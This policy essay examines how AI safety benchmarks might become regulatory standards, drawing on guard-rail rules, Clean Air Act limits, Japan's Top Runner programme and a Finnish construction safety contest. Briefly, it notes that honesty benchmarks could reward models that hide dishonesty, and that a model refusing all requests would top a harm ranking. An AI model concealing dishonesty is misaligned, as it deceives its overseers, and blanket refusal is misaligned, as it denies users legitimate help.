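# AI safety benchmarks, safety standards and the risk of keeping outdated rules

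## Safety standards, safety benchmarks and the proposed cycle between them

A safety standard is a stated requirement, voluntary or binding, for a product or its maker, meant to limit harm. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems on some property related to safety, such as honesty. In *Race to the Top*, Isabella Duan (2022) proposed that the two could reinforce each other. Good benchmarks would make AI developers compete on safety, the competition would bring out the best available safety technology, and regulators could then choose sensible standards and replace them in time.

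### Who writes standards, and what makes them binding

Governments write some standards themselves, but more often a private body drafts them and the law adopts them, an approach that US law prefers. Circular A-119, a directive that the US Office of Management and Budget revised in 2016, requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of government-made ones unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. To qualify as a consensus body, an association must open its proceedings to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, allow time for objections, hear procedural appeals and reach general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. The best-known standards bodies include ISO, which works internationally, and the European committees CEN and CENELEC, which often write standards at the European Commission's request. The National Institute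 of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US government.

A published standard is voluntary until something else makes it binding. The most direct way is for a regulation to cite it, so that everyone the regulation covers must comply. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing about AI standards while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, say that in the US, informal good practice among engineers usually becomes a private standard and then regulation. The EU tends to pass a broadly worded law first and leave standards bodies to fill in the detail.

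A buyer can also write a standard into a contract, and the US government does so routinely, since the OMB directive covers procurement as well as regulation. In a negligence suit, a judge or jury may take an industry standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, so a firm that ignores even a voluntary standard runs a legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, has repeatedly implied that following independent standards on AI ethics may help a company show that it complies with the law, or may even be legally required.

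They acknowledge that the system has flaws. Industry employees fill many of the seats, the process is slow (though faster than much of government), and a copy of a single standard often costs hundreds of dollars.

### Design, performance and management standards

The American rules for guard rails on building sites contain three different kinds of requirement. Under the eCFR's *Fall protection systems criteria and practices*, the federal construction rule as it stood in August 2026, a guard rail must withstand a force of at least 200 pounds, outward or downward, at any point along its top edge. This is a performance standard because it prescribes a measured result and leaves the technique open. Few rules consist only of performance standards, and this one also sets the rail's height at 42 inches, give or take three, and forbids steel banding as a top rail.

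*Guardrail Systems* (1994), an appendix to the same rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), specifies two-by-four posts no more than eight feet apart for wooden guardrails, with a two-by-four top rail and a one-by-six middle rail. A standard that prescribes a particular technique or component like this is a design standard. Builders don't have to follow the appendix, but they have a good reason to, because the main rule treats matching components as meeting the limit on how far a rail may sag under load. The appendix still takes its lumber sizes from a document dated January 1970.

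Some work, such as work at the leading edge of a half-built floor, leaves no practical place for a rail. An employer who can demonstrate this may rely on a written fall protection plan. A qualified person must prepare the plan for that site and keep it up to date, and it must include the reasons rails, nets and harnesses will not work. After a fall or a near miss, the employer must investigate whether the plan needs changing. These requirements are an example of a management standard, which prescribes an organisation's procedures, such as risk assessment and record keeping.

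Design standards are easy to inspect, but they give builders no credit for better ideas. Most regulation has traditionally been prescriptive in this way, according to The Regulatory Review's *Types of Regulation* (2016), although OMB directs agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer drew on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concluded that management standards can work when firms differ widely and regulators find it hard to monitor what the firms produce. The weakness they identify is that it is not entirely clear what counts as good management.

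A performance standard avoids that ambiguity only if there is a test for it. For AI systems, the closest equivalent to the 200-pound load is a benchmark.

### What a benchmark contains

A benchmark consists of items, a rule for grading each answer, and a way of combining the grades. In an invented item from a truthfulness benchmark, the system must say whether antibiotics cure the common cold by choosing "yes", "no", "only in adults" or "only if taken early". The answer "no" earns one point and the others earn nothing. A system that correctly answers 820 of 1,000 such items scores 82 per cent.

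Grading gets harder when the item is open-ended. If the same system is asked to advise a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold, many different replies would be acceptable. Evaluators then write a rubric, a list of what a good reply must contain, and often have another language model apply it. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends checking these automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It also asks evaluators to define in advance the exact property they mean to measure and to justify their choice of tasks. Both requests concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure.

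A benchmark measures a system but sets no required level, so a score of 82 per cent does not establish whether the system is safe enough. The Network's guide does not cover the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft voluntary practices in January 2026, also treats benchmarks as measurement instruments that cannot serve every purpose of evaluation. To turn a benchmark into a performance standard, somebody has to add a threshold, name the firms that must reach it and decide what happens to those that fall short.

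The terms "standard" and "benchmark" overlap somewhat, because OMB counts test methods as standards. A standards body could therefore standardise how to run a benchmark without setting a passing score. Where such measurement standards are mainly empirical, OMB expects agencies to scrutinise them less than standards with less objective content. Agreeing on a test method is probably easier than agreeing on a passing score.

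In AI policy, "standard" often means a conditional rule. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, defined a safety standard as a policy that a developer agrees or is legally required to follow. It consists of a triggering condition, which tracks the properties of a particular AI system, and obligations that apply once the system meets that condition. In his example, the trigger is a capacity for autonomous replication, which roughly means that the system could run copies of itself and earn enough to pay for the computing. The developer must then spend at least 5 per cent of the training cost on information-security audits over a month before deployment. The trigger may depend on a direct test of a dangerous capability or on a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training.

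Benchmarks could serve either part of Clymer's definition. A test of dangerous capability determines whether the obligations apply, and a high score on it is a bad result. A test of honesty or robustness could define what the developer has to achieve. Duan's proposal depends on this second use, where a high score is the goal and developers compete for it.

### The four links in Duan's argument

Duan published her essay on 3 December 2022. It describes the cycle in only a few sentences, under the label "A route to future-proof governance", as one of several benefits of benchmarks. When spelled out, the cycle has four links, each of which depends on a separate assumption.

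**A benchmark can create competition.** Duan observes that widely accepted benchmarks influence peer review and research funding, and that researchers try to beat the best published result. This assumes that developers care how they rank and cannot hide a poor ranking. She acknowledges that a laboratory has little reason to improve if it can test in private and conceal the result. Laboratories also used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Some benchmarks attract little competition. SafeLife, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, received few submissions and had little influence.

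Competition improves safety technology if the easiest way to get a higher score is to build a safer system. Duan cites a Finnish safety contest among construction firms as a precedent, but she concedes that a naive honesty benchmark might favour models that can hide their dishonesty.

Benchmark results show what is achievable. If the best system scores 95 per cent, a regulator has evidence that 95 per cent is possible and does not have to rely on the industry's claims about what is too difficult. This inference assumes that developers show their best work, even when a good result might become next year's legal minimum. It also assumes that other firms can match in ordinary use what one well-funded laboratory achieves under test conditions. An achievable score may also be inadequate, because the best-scoring system may still be too dangerous to release. A regulator who sets the requirement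 from the best score would not notice this.

**Regulators set standards accordingly, and update them.** Somebody in authority must follow the results, have the legal power to change the requirement and be willing to use it. OMB requires agencies to review the standards they cite in regulation and suggests doing so every three to five years. Agencies may keep an older version when the newer one would add costs that its benefits do not justify. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that private standards bodies can move faster. Someone who had written an earlier report on AI standards replied beneath their essay that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else, and have difficulty influencing the leaders themselves.

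### Choosing wrongly and holding on too long

Duan wants the cycle to stop regulators from choosing the wrong standard at the start and from keeping a standard after it has become obsolete. These errors need different remedies because regulators usually choose the wrong standard out of ignorance, while an obsolete one can survive even when people know it is obsolete.

Measurement helps most when regulators lack knowledge, and guard rails are again an example. In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards studied them at OSHA's request, largely because little technical literature supported the prescriptive rules then in force. Fattal, Cattaneo and colleagues proposed a replacement in *A Model Performance Standard for Guardrails*, basing most of their reasoning on the Bureau's own experiments and analysis. OSHA got this evidence by commissioning research, without a contest between manufacturers,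 so competition is only one source of the knowledge that Duan wants regulators to have.

A regulator with no measurements can still require procedures and have someone audit them. Duan thinks this approach is fragile on its own because, without a number to check against, much depends on the auditor's discretion. The auditor may be incompetent, have its own interests, or compete for clients by being lenient. Duan would therefore use benchmarks alongside process audits.

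Keeping a rule too long is the harder error to correct with data. In a letter about a fall-protection product, OSHA (1995) agreed that the posts of wooden guard rails should consist of two two-by-fours, but said it would accept one if the builder followed the agency's appendix. The appendix was barely a year old, so it was hardly obsolete, and a single letter is weak evidence. Still, a benchmark would not have filled a gap in the agency's knowledge, because the agency already preferred a stronger specification than the one it had written and continued to accept.

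### Why Duan expects too few benchmarks

The cycle cannot start without good benchmarks, and Duan argues that nobody has enough reason to build them. She roughly estimates that a modern benchmark takes two or three researchers less than a year and costs about $30,000. The conceptual work is a bigger obstacle than the money, since anyone who wants to measure honesty must first decide what it means for a model to believe something. Researchers also gain prestige from established benchmarks, while building a new one is a risk that seldom benefits them, especially early in their careers.

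Developers have mixed motives. Duan reasons that a laboratory concerned only with prestige and revenue would prefer a poor benchmark or none, because a good one would force it to spend more on safety than it wanted to. Even a conscientious laboratory may hesitate to publish a test that makes its models look bad, and its rivals may distrust the test anyway.

Others at the time shared Duan's view that there was a shortage of benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, a call open until August 2023, said the field lacked good benchmarks and offered up to $500,000 in total for ideas. There are now enough public benchmarks in general that the Network advises evaluators to start by surveying them. But its guide mostly covers capability tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), which are closer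 to what Duan had in mind.

She writes that governments may have the right incentives to pay for benchmarks as a public good but lack the technical and strategic skill to make them well. This is in some tension with the last step of her cycle, in which the same governments have to understand benchmark results well enough to base legal requirements on them.

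## From benchmark scores to a required level of safety

Even a government that understands benchmark results perfectly has to choose a required score from the range that different systems achieve. If a regulator bases the required level on what existing technology has achieved, it is setting a technology-based standard. US regulators have set limits on air pollution this way since the 1990s, and Japanese regulators have done the same for energy efficiency.

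### Four limits for ten models

Suppose evaluators send the same harmful requests to ten AI models, which answer 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 44 per cent of them. A regulator could set the maximum allowed rate at the lowest of these figures, the mean of the lowest five, the median or the mean of all ten.

| Limit | Highest rate allowed | Models that pass | What the others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
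| Best result | 2% | 1 | The runner-up must halve its rate, and the worst model must cut its rate by 95% |
| Mean of the best five | 5.8% | 3 | The 8% model must cut its rate by just over a quarter, the worst by 87% |
| Median | 11% | 5 | The 12% model needs a small improvement, the worst a cut of 75% |
| Mean of all ten | 15% | 7 | The 20% model must cut its rate by a quarter, the worst by two-thirds |

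A limit set at the best result depends on a single measurement, so one lucky test or one unusual model decides what everybody has to do. A limit set at the mean of all ten models is loosened by poor performers. If the worst model let through 94 per cent instead of 44, the mean would rise to 20 per cent and an eighth model would pass, although no model had become safer. The mean of the best five would not change. That limit is still demanding, since two of those five models fail it.

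### How the Clean Air Act sets a minimum

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants such as mercury. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require the greatest reduction in emissions that it judges achievable, taking cost into account, but also set a minimum standard, known as the floor. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2014), the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average that the best-performing 12 per cent achieve, counting only plants for which the EPA has emissions data. If a category has fewer than 30 plants, the average is based on the best five instead. A new plant must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. For the ten AI models, this rule would give a floor of 5.8 per cent for models already on the market and 2 per cent for new ones.

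The calculation is less simple in practice. Cole (2011), in *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants (NESHAP) Maximum Achievable Control Technology*, worked through it for coal- and oil-fired power stations, using data the EPA had collected in a national survey the year before. Analysts divided the generating units into seven groups by fuel and design, discarded 14 suspicious averages and ranked the rest from cleanest to dirtiest. The largest coal-burning group had 1,082 units, so they used the best 130 to set the floor for most pollutants. Only 388 of the 1,082 had mercury data, so they used 47 to set the mercury floor. The EPA had mercury data for 11 units that burn low-grade coal close to the mine, and the floor for that group came from just two. For 78 oil-burning units that run only occasionally, the EPA prescribed working practices instead of a numerical limit.

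A plain average of the best units would have made a poor limit. Emissions vary from one test to the next, and Cole points out that the best performers themselves could exceed their own average half the time or more. The EPA therefore used a 99 per cent upper prediction limit, a level that a unit performing like the best ones should exceed in only one test out of a hundred. For data that follow a normal distribution, the formula is:

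limit = x̄ + t × √(s² × (1/n + 1/m))

Here x̄ is the mean of the best performers' results, s² is their variance, n is the number of results, and m is the number of future test runs in each compliance check. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when n is small.

For the five best AI models, x̄ is 5.8, s² is 10.2 and t is about 3.75. If each compliance check averages three runs, the limit is roughly 14.5 per cent, and six models pass, up from three. The statistical allowance more than doubles the permitted rate, bringing it almost to the mean of all ten models. Most of the increase comes from the differences between the five models and from the small sample, so it is a poor measure of how much any one model's behaviour varies. The environmental consultancy ALL4 reports that in August 2013 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to EPA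 rules, required the agency to explain how a prediction limit satisfied the statute.

In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), a case about brick and ceramics kilns, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, had already rejected a looser way of setting the floor. In 2002 the EPA proposed limits for large existing brick kilns based on the most effective pollution controls it had found. Manufacturers objected that many kilns had no sewer connection for a wet scrubber's waste water, and that fitting the other devices would affect production. The EPA then left kilns with those devices out of its ranking and based the final limit on a less effective technology. The court held that the "best performing" kilns are the ones with the lowest emissions, whether or not every other kiln can match them.

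The EPA had also set some limits at the emissions level of the worst kiln using the chosen technology, arguing that this allowed for normal variation. In the AI example, if the 5 per cent and 20 per cent models used the same filter, this method could produce a limit of 20 per cent. The court rejected the method because the EPA had not shown that the worst kilns' emissions predicted how much the best kilns' emissions varied. It struck down all the standards, almost four years after the EPA had issued them. A precise formula in a statute makes it hard for an agency to give way to industry, but it also gives opponents specific grounds to sue.

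The standards do not tighten automatically. The EPA must review each one at least every eight years, considering developments in practices, processes and control technologies, and revise it "as necessary". When calculating the 12 per cent, the agency leaves out plants that only recently reached the strictest emission rates, so a firm that has just installed excellent controls does not immediately raise the requirement for its competitors. This may weaken the ratchet effect, the incentive to hold back performance when good results lead to stricter targets.

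### Top Runner and the best product on the market

Japan introduced its Top Runner programme in 1998, initially for 11 products including cars and air conditioners. *Top Runner Program* (2015), an official guide from Japan's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, explains how the agency sets a target. A working group measures the products on the market with the industry's help and finds the most efficient one. It then adds the improvement it expects from further technical progress and chooses a target year three to ten years ahead. The added improvement moves the programme slightly towards technology forcing, which means requiring a level that no available technology yet meets.

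The working group doesn't always base the target on the most efficient product. It leaves out custom-made goods, products that a company probably sells at a loss to improve its image, and products whose safety and reliability nobody has properly evaluated. It also leaves out technologies with a very small market share and an uncertain future, because a target based on them could drive ordinary products off the market. It may still consider these technologies when it estimates future progress.

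Each manufacturer's average, weighted by the number of units it ships in each category, has to meet the target. A company can keep selling an inefficient product if it sells enough efficient ones. Averaging makes sense for electricity, where the aim is to reduce total consumption, but it would be a weak rule for AI misuse. Suppose a developer has one model that scores 2 per cent and handles nine-tenths of its requests, and another that scores 30 per cent and handles the rest. The weighted average is 4.8 per cent, which meets a 5.8 per cent limit, but anyone with a harmful request can choose the worse model.

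*Top Runner Approach for home appliances and equipment in Japan* (Kim, 2025) compares the efficiency gains that officials expected with those that manufacturers achieved.

| Product | Period | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Copying machines | 1997–2006 | 30.9% | 72.5% |
| Gas cooking appliances | 2002–2008 | 20.3% | 25.8% |
| Electric rice cookers | 2003–2008 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
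| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| Vending machines | 2005–2012 | 33.9% | 48.8% |
| Small wall-mounted air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Routers | 2006–2010 | 16.3% | 40.9% |
| Television sets | 2008–2012 | 37.0% | 60.6% |

Eight of the nine categories in the table did better than expected, and four of them more than doubled the forecast. Air conditioners did not, contrary to Kim's summary that every category did. The gains are impressive, but there is no comparison with what would have happened without the programme. The targets may also have been too easy, given how far manufacturers beat them.

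The air conditioner standard due in April 2027 shows some of the costs. Japan Today's *Japan household air conditioner prices to rise as makers meet new standards*, from 2026, reports that Daikin, the largest manufacturer, plans to charge about 20 to 30 per cent more for compliant models, which need larger heat exchangers and better compressors. More expensive raw materials are also raising prices across the industry. Buyers should recover some of the money through lower electricity bills. Nippon.com's *Japanese Consumers Rush to Buy Air Conditioners Before New Standards Introduced* gives an official estimate of the savings for a medium-sized room: about ¥12,600 a year, or roughly ¥180,000 over a service life of 14 years. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were 19.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, partly because people were buying before the change. Many of those units will presumably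 still be running in the late 2030s.

A long lead time also means that a target rests on old evidence when it takes effect. TransportPolicy.net's profile *Japan* records that the country's first fuel-economy targets for lorries and buses were based on the best vehicles of 2002 and became fully enforceable in 2015. An AI regulator that allowed the same 13 years would be enforcing a limit based on systems that nobody used any more.

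### Different limits for different products

Both programmes sort products into groups before ranking them. The Japanese guide gives the example of televisions between 15 and 21 inches. If they shared one target, the most efficient 15-inch set would determine it, and manufacturers would find it practically impossible to make a 21-inch set that complied. The target therefore rises with screen size.

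This is fairer, but it gives manufacturers a reason to change whatever feature determines the target. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japanese fuel-economy rules, which give a car an easier target once its weight passes certain thresholds. They found an unusually large number of cars at those thresholds. They estimated that manufacturers had responded to the rules by making 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, which increases fuel use and makes the cars more dangerous to other people. They roughly estimated the loss to society at $1 billion a year. In their simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target for all cars if firms could not trade credits with one another, but less efficient if they could.

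AI regulators would face similar pressure to make exceptions. A coding assistant that helps security researchers will receive legitimate requests that look harmful, so a separate limit for such tools might be reasonable. But developers of general chatbots would then have an incentive to present their products as security tools.

### What the regulator needs besides the scores

A model that refuses every request lets through no harmful ones, so it would rank first. Japan's agency handles the equivalent problem by defining efficiency as using less energy while providing the same utility. An AI regulator would need a second measurement, such as how often each model refuses harmless requests. If the regulator disqualified the 2 per cent model for refusing a third of them, the best five would be the models at 4, 5, 8, 10 and 12 per cent, with a mean of 7.8 per cent. This would loosen the limit,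 but only two of the remaining nine models would pass.

Measurement error matters most for models close to the limit. A model whose true rate is 5 per cent should pass a limit of 5.8 per cent, but on a test of 1,000 independent requests it will fail by chance about one time in nine. With 100 requests it will fail more than one time in three. A regulator can require a longer test or allow a margin, as the EPA does, but a margin also lets through some models whose true rate is above the limit. All this assumes that the benchmark measures the right thing, which is a separate and harder problem.

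The regulator also has to decide when to consider cost. As the D.C. Circuit explained, the EPA sets the floor for hazardous pollutants without considering cost, then asks whether a stricter limit is achievable given cost, energy use and other environmental effects. Because the floor excludes cost, firms can't cite expense to oppose a level that some competitors already reach. For AI, the relevant burdens would include the computing power for additional filters, slower replies and harmless requests that users have to rephrase.

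Other firms may not be able to reproduce the best result. The 2 per cent model might depend on a filter that its developer trained on private records of past attacks, which a smaller company does not have. In the United States, the brick-kiln ruling requires the EPA to count the best performers even if others cannot copy them, whereas Japan's working groups can leave out a product whose technology is too unusual. The American approach protects the public from firms' self-serving claims that a limit is too strict, but in AI it could leave the market to whichever developer has the most data. A regulator could check whether the result is reproducible by asking a second developer to try the method before the limit becomes binding.

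### When the best available is not safe enough

A regulator could get all of this right and still permit too much harm. If people make a million harmful attempts against models that just meet the 5.8 per cent limit, 58,000 will succeed. Even the best model would allow 20,000. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.8 per cent chance of success, 12 attempts would give better than even odds of at least one success. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the requests are for, which the distribution of scores doesn't show. It might be tolerable for insults, but it would be terrible for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon.

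Alternatively, a regulator can start from the harm. It decides how much risk is tolerable, estimates how many attempts people will make and how often a success leads to injury, and works back to a permitted success rate. If it accepts ten successes per million attempts, the limit is 0.001 per cent, which is 2,000 times lower than the best model's result, and no model passes. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because evaluators would need to send a model about 300,000 independent harmful requests without a single success to be 95 per cent confident that it met the limit.

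US regulators first tried to base limits on risk. Before 1990, the Clean Air Act told the EPA to set limits that protected public health with an "ample margin of safety". This was very difficult to apply to a substance with no known safe dose. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1994) describes a dispute over vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the limit had to be zero because the EPA could consider only health. The EPA argued that, because the harmful dose was uncertain, it could choose a limit that plants could meet with the best available technology, which would cut emissions by 95 per cent. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) reports that the agency set standards for only seven substances in two decades.

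The seven substances are the best argument for technology-based standards, which let a regulator act before it knows exactly how dangerous something is. AI regulators face much the same uncertainty, since nobody can say with confidence how many people will attempt serious misuse or how much difference a model's help would make.

In 1990, Congress kept the health-based test but made it the second step. The EPA first sets a technology-based limit for a category of plants. It then has eight years, or nine for the earliest categories, to decide whether the remaining risk requires a stricter limit. For known, probable or possible carcinogens, the EPA must set a further standard if the person most exposed to a plant's emissions still has an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. The one-in-a-million figure determines when the agency must act, and the standard it sets must provide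 an ample margin of safety.

Low risk can also make the rules less demanding. The EPA may stop regulating a category of plants if none of them exposes anyone to a cancer risk above one in a million and the category meets further conditions for other kinds of harm. Without a provision like this, firms might have to keep matching the best performer long after the danger had become negligible.

The American sequence would suit AI harms that are frequent but limited, because regulators could require the achievable level of safety at once and learn from experience how much risk remained. It would be a poor choice for catastrophic harms, where any period of learning may be unacceptable. For requests about biological weapons, a regulator would do better to set the tolerable level of risk first and keep a model off the market until it met that level. If none of the ten models met it alone, their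 developers might still meet it by adding other measures, such as checking who has access or watching for repeated attempts. The regulator would then have to test the whole service, because the model's benchmark score would measure only part of the protection.

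## How standards and rankings change investment in safety technology

A legal limit or published ranking makes AI systems safer only if developers respond by spending more on safety or spending the same money better. They may do so to protect their reputation, to avoid a penalty they expect, or because a rule guarantees buyers for safety technology. Duan's cycle relies mainly on reputation, since developers compete over scores before any regulator sets a limit.

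### Reputation and the Finnish building contest

Duan cites as a precedent a contest among construction firms in Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki. Ranking the sites by their accidents would mostly have rewarded luck. According to *Building in Safety* (2004), a collection of examples from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, a typical site lasts about a year, employs about 20 people and has two accidents. Even if every site were equally dangerous and accidents happened independently, about one site in seven would have none and another one in seven would have four or more.

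The regional labour inspectorate and the Finnish Institute of Occupational Health had developed an alternative, the TR method, in 1992 and 1993. An observer walks round the site and marks each item, such as a ladder, a machine or somebody's way of working, as correct or not correct, and the score is the percentage marked correct. In *The validity of the TR safety observation method on building construction*, observers made an average of 144 observations per site. Someone who already knew the safety rules needed only a few hours of training.

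The contest started in 1997. By 2004, 26 firms were taking part, which together did almost three-quarters of the region's construction work, and inspectors were assessing 130 to 150 sites a year. Every firm could see how the others had done. According to EU-OSHA, the participants' average score rose from 65 to 82 per cent, and their accident frequency fell by 20 per cent in four years. The agency cites an estimate of up to 500 fewer accidents a year. In a 2010 evaluation, Heikki Laitinen and Kari Päivärinta reported that inspections were unannounced and that over 70 per cent of sites took part. They estimated that the contest prevented 4,000 accidents a year.

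Some of the contest's design is good. Inspectors had scored sites for four years beforehand, which provides a baseline. Unannounced visits give firms little chance to tidy up first. The contest also ranked firms on observed conditions and recorded accidents only for comparison, so nobody had an obvious reason to hide an injury. In the validity study, groups of sites with better scores had lower accident rates, although a single site's accident rate varied too much by chance to be informative.

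But the firms chose to take part, and the non-participants also scored fairly high, at 77 per cent. EU-OSHA attributes this to the participants' good example, though something else could equally have been making the whole industry safer. If the non-participants also started at 65 per cent, the participants gained only five points more.

Many other things could explain the industry's progress. The Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries, the employers' body, attributes it to more systematic management, better protective equipment, changed attitudes and tighter regulation. Companies also ran their own programmes. *Accident Rate Down From 57 to 9 in Five Years* (Leino, Elfving and Ballard) describes one at the builder Skanska Finland, where lost-time accidents fell from 57 to 9 per million working hours between 2005 and 2009. Two of its three authors worked for Skanska, and the contest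 may have been part of the company's motivation, so this case doesn't settle what caused the progress either.

The estimate of 4,000 prevented accidents is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. If 500 fewer accidents correspond to the 20 per cent fall, the participants had only about 2,500 accidents a year to begin with. The later estimate may cover more firms or a longer decline, but it still depends on a guess about how many accidents there would have been without the contest, which a before-and-after comparison cannot show.

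Research on similar schemes provides only weak evidence. ODPHP's *Interventions to prevent injuries in construction workers*, a US health agency's summary of a systematic review, reports that regional campaigns and inspections may not reduce non-fatal injuries, while broad campaigns within a company may. The evidence was of very low quality overall. Another review, *Active behaviour change safety interventions in the construction industry*, found that monitoring and feedback worked better than instruction, which fits the Finnish approach, but it also rated the underlying studies as poor. The contest probably led firms to put more effort into whatever the inspectors scored, but it is much less certain how many injuries that prevented.

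The effort seems to have lasted in Uusimaa. The Confederation of Finnish Construction Industries' *The best result in the Uusimaa occupational safety competition* (2026) gives a combined score of 94.4 per cent for 2025, the highest in 29 years. A similar contest in Eastern Finland has ended, which may show whether firms keep investing when they are no longer ranked. In the Confederation's *The occupational safety competition in the building construction industry has ended* (2026), one company promises to keep measuring its sites and rewarding employees for safe work. The promise is encouraging but weak evidence, since a company would be unlikely to announce that it was stopping.

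### A guaranteed market for safety technology

Reputation gives a firm a reason to improve the products it sells, but the safety technology in them may come from a supplier that the public has never heard of, and that supplier needs customers. For example, a company might be able to develop a filter against harmful requests for $50 million and sell it to each AI developer for $10 million. If only two of ten developers would buy it voluntarily, the company would lose $30 million, so it would not develop the filter. If a rule required all ten to use a filter of this kind, its sales could reach $100 million. The rule would then encourage research that the regulator neither funds nor directs.

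Governments can also create demand without a mandate. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* proposes tax credits and procurement incentives for AI safety. It presents these as a complement to regulation, suited to a deregulatory climate because they impose no compliance costs and do not slow development. Taxpayers bear the cost instead, and a credit for safety spending also pays for work that developers would have done anyway, and for work that achieves nothing, unless somebody can measure the result. Procurement has an advantage because the government can refuse to buy a system that fails its test.

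### Technology forcing and the catalytic converter

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 combined a guaranteed market for cleaner technology with a severe penalty. It required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models by the 1976 model year. No carmaker had a production car that could meet these limits. The fine for selling cars that broke the rules was up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost.

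Manufacturers and their suppliers put much of their effort into the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Corning, a glass and ceramics company, developed a ceramic honeycomb to carry the catalyst. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, so the EPA also had to require filling stations to offer unleaded fuel. The strict emissions limit, which is usually credited with prompting the invention, would have achieved little without this change to a product that carmakers didn't make.

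The Act let the EPA postpone the deadline by one year if, among other conditions, the technology was not available. The agency refused the carmakers' request in 1972. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back, partly because wrongly shutting down a major manufacturer looked more harmful than another year of dirtier cars. The EPA then granted the extra year but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 models had converters. After more postponements, the full limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect in 1980 and 1981, and Congress weakened the one for nitrogen oxides.

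The programme missed its deadlines by five or six years but still put a new technology into nearly every new American car. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the Act, but drivers probably would not have paid for converters themselves, since most of the benefit of cleaner air goes to other people.

A demand like this works only if firms believe that the regulator will enforce it. If developing the technology costs 100 and the penalty for not having it is 400, a firm should invest as long as it thinks the chance of enforcement is above one in four. But this chance depends on what the other firms do. If they all miss the deadline, the regulator must either close the industry or give way, and everyone knows it will give way. If one firm meets the limit, its rivals can no longer claim that doing so was impossible.

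The demand is therefore most credible when an independent supplier might solve the problem, since it has no stake in proving the problem unsolvable. Penalties that a government would impose also help, which is why the interim limits of 1973 mattered. Politicians may not enforce a sales ban against a large employer, but a charge that rises with each missed target is easier to collect. The regulator also needs a test that everyone accepts. An instrument at the exhaust pipe can measure a car's emissions, but an AI regulator that demanded a 90 per cent cut in deceptive answers would first have to agree with developers on how to count them, and they could spend years arguing about that instead of working on the technology.

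### Why a firm may hold back its best result

A regulator that bases limits on results already achieved avoids demanding the impossible, but it also gives developers a reason to hide good results, a problem known as the ratchet effect. Suppose an AI developer can gain $3 million in new business by publishing an unusually good safety score this year. The regulator would respond with a tighter limit, which would cost the developer an extra $2 million in each of the next two years. Publishing would therefore cost $1 million more than it brings in, so the developer withholds the score. The regulator then sees a mediocre score and concludes that nothing better is achievable.

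If the tighter limit cost the developer 2 in only one of those years, publishing would leave it 1 ahead. Slower revision therefore makes firms more willing to show what they can do, but also keeps an old limit in force for longer.

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the general case in 1980. In his model, a firm earns a bonus *b* for each unit by which it beats its target, and the next target rises by a fraction λ of that excess. One extra unit today thus raises next year's target by λ, and the effect fades in later years. If the firm discounts future money at a rate *r* per year, the bonus is worth only:

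b / (1 + λ/r)

Five-sixths of the incentive disappears when the target rises by half of any excess and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The loss is smaller for an impatient firm, such as a start-up that needs customers this year to survive, and larger for an established developer that expects to face the same regulator for a long time. The established developer may well have the best safety technology.

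In 1985, Andrei Shleifer proposed a remedy that economists call yardstick competition, in which a regulator sets a monopoly's prices from the costs of similar firms elsewhere. The same idea works for safety scores. Suppose five developers' models answer 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 per cent of harmful requests, and each developer's limit is the average of the other four rates. The developer at 2 per cent gets a limit of 6.75 per cent. If it pretended that 5 per cent was its best, its own limit would not change and its competitors' limits would become easier, so it would gain nothing by understating what it can do.

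Collusion defeats this, because if all five agree to stay at 10 per cent, each gets a limit of 10 per cent and none has to spend anything. American carmakers may once have colluded in this way. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest of them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. Such a pact could not loosen the limits in the 1970 Act, because Congress had not based them on what any manufacturer had achieved.

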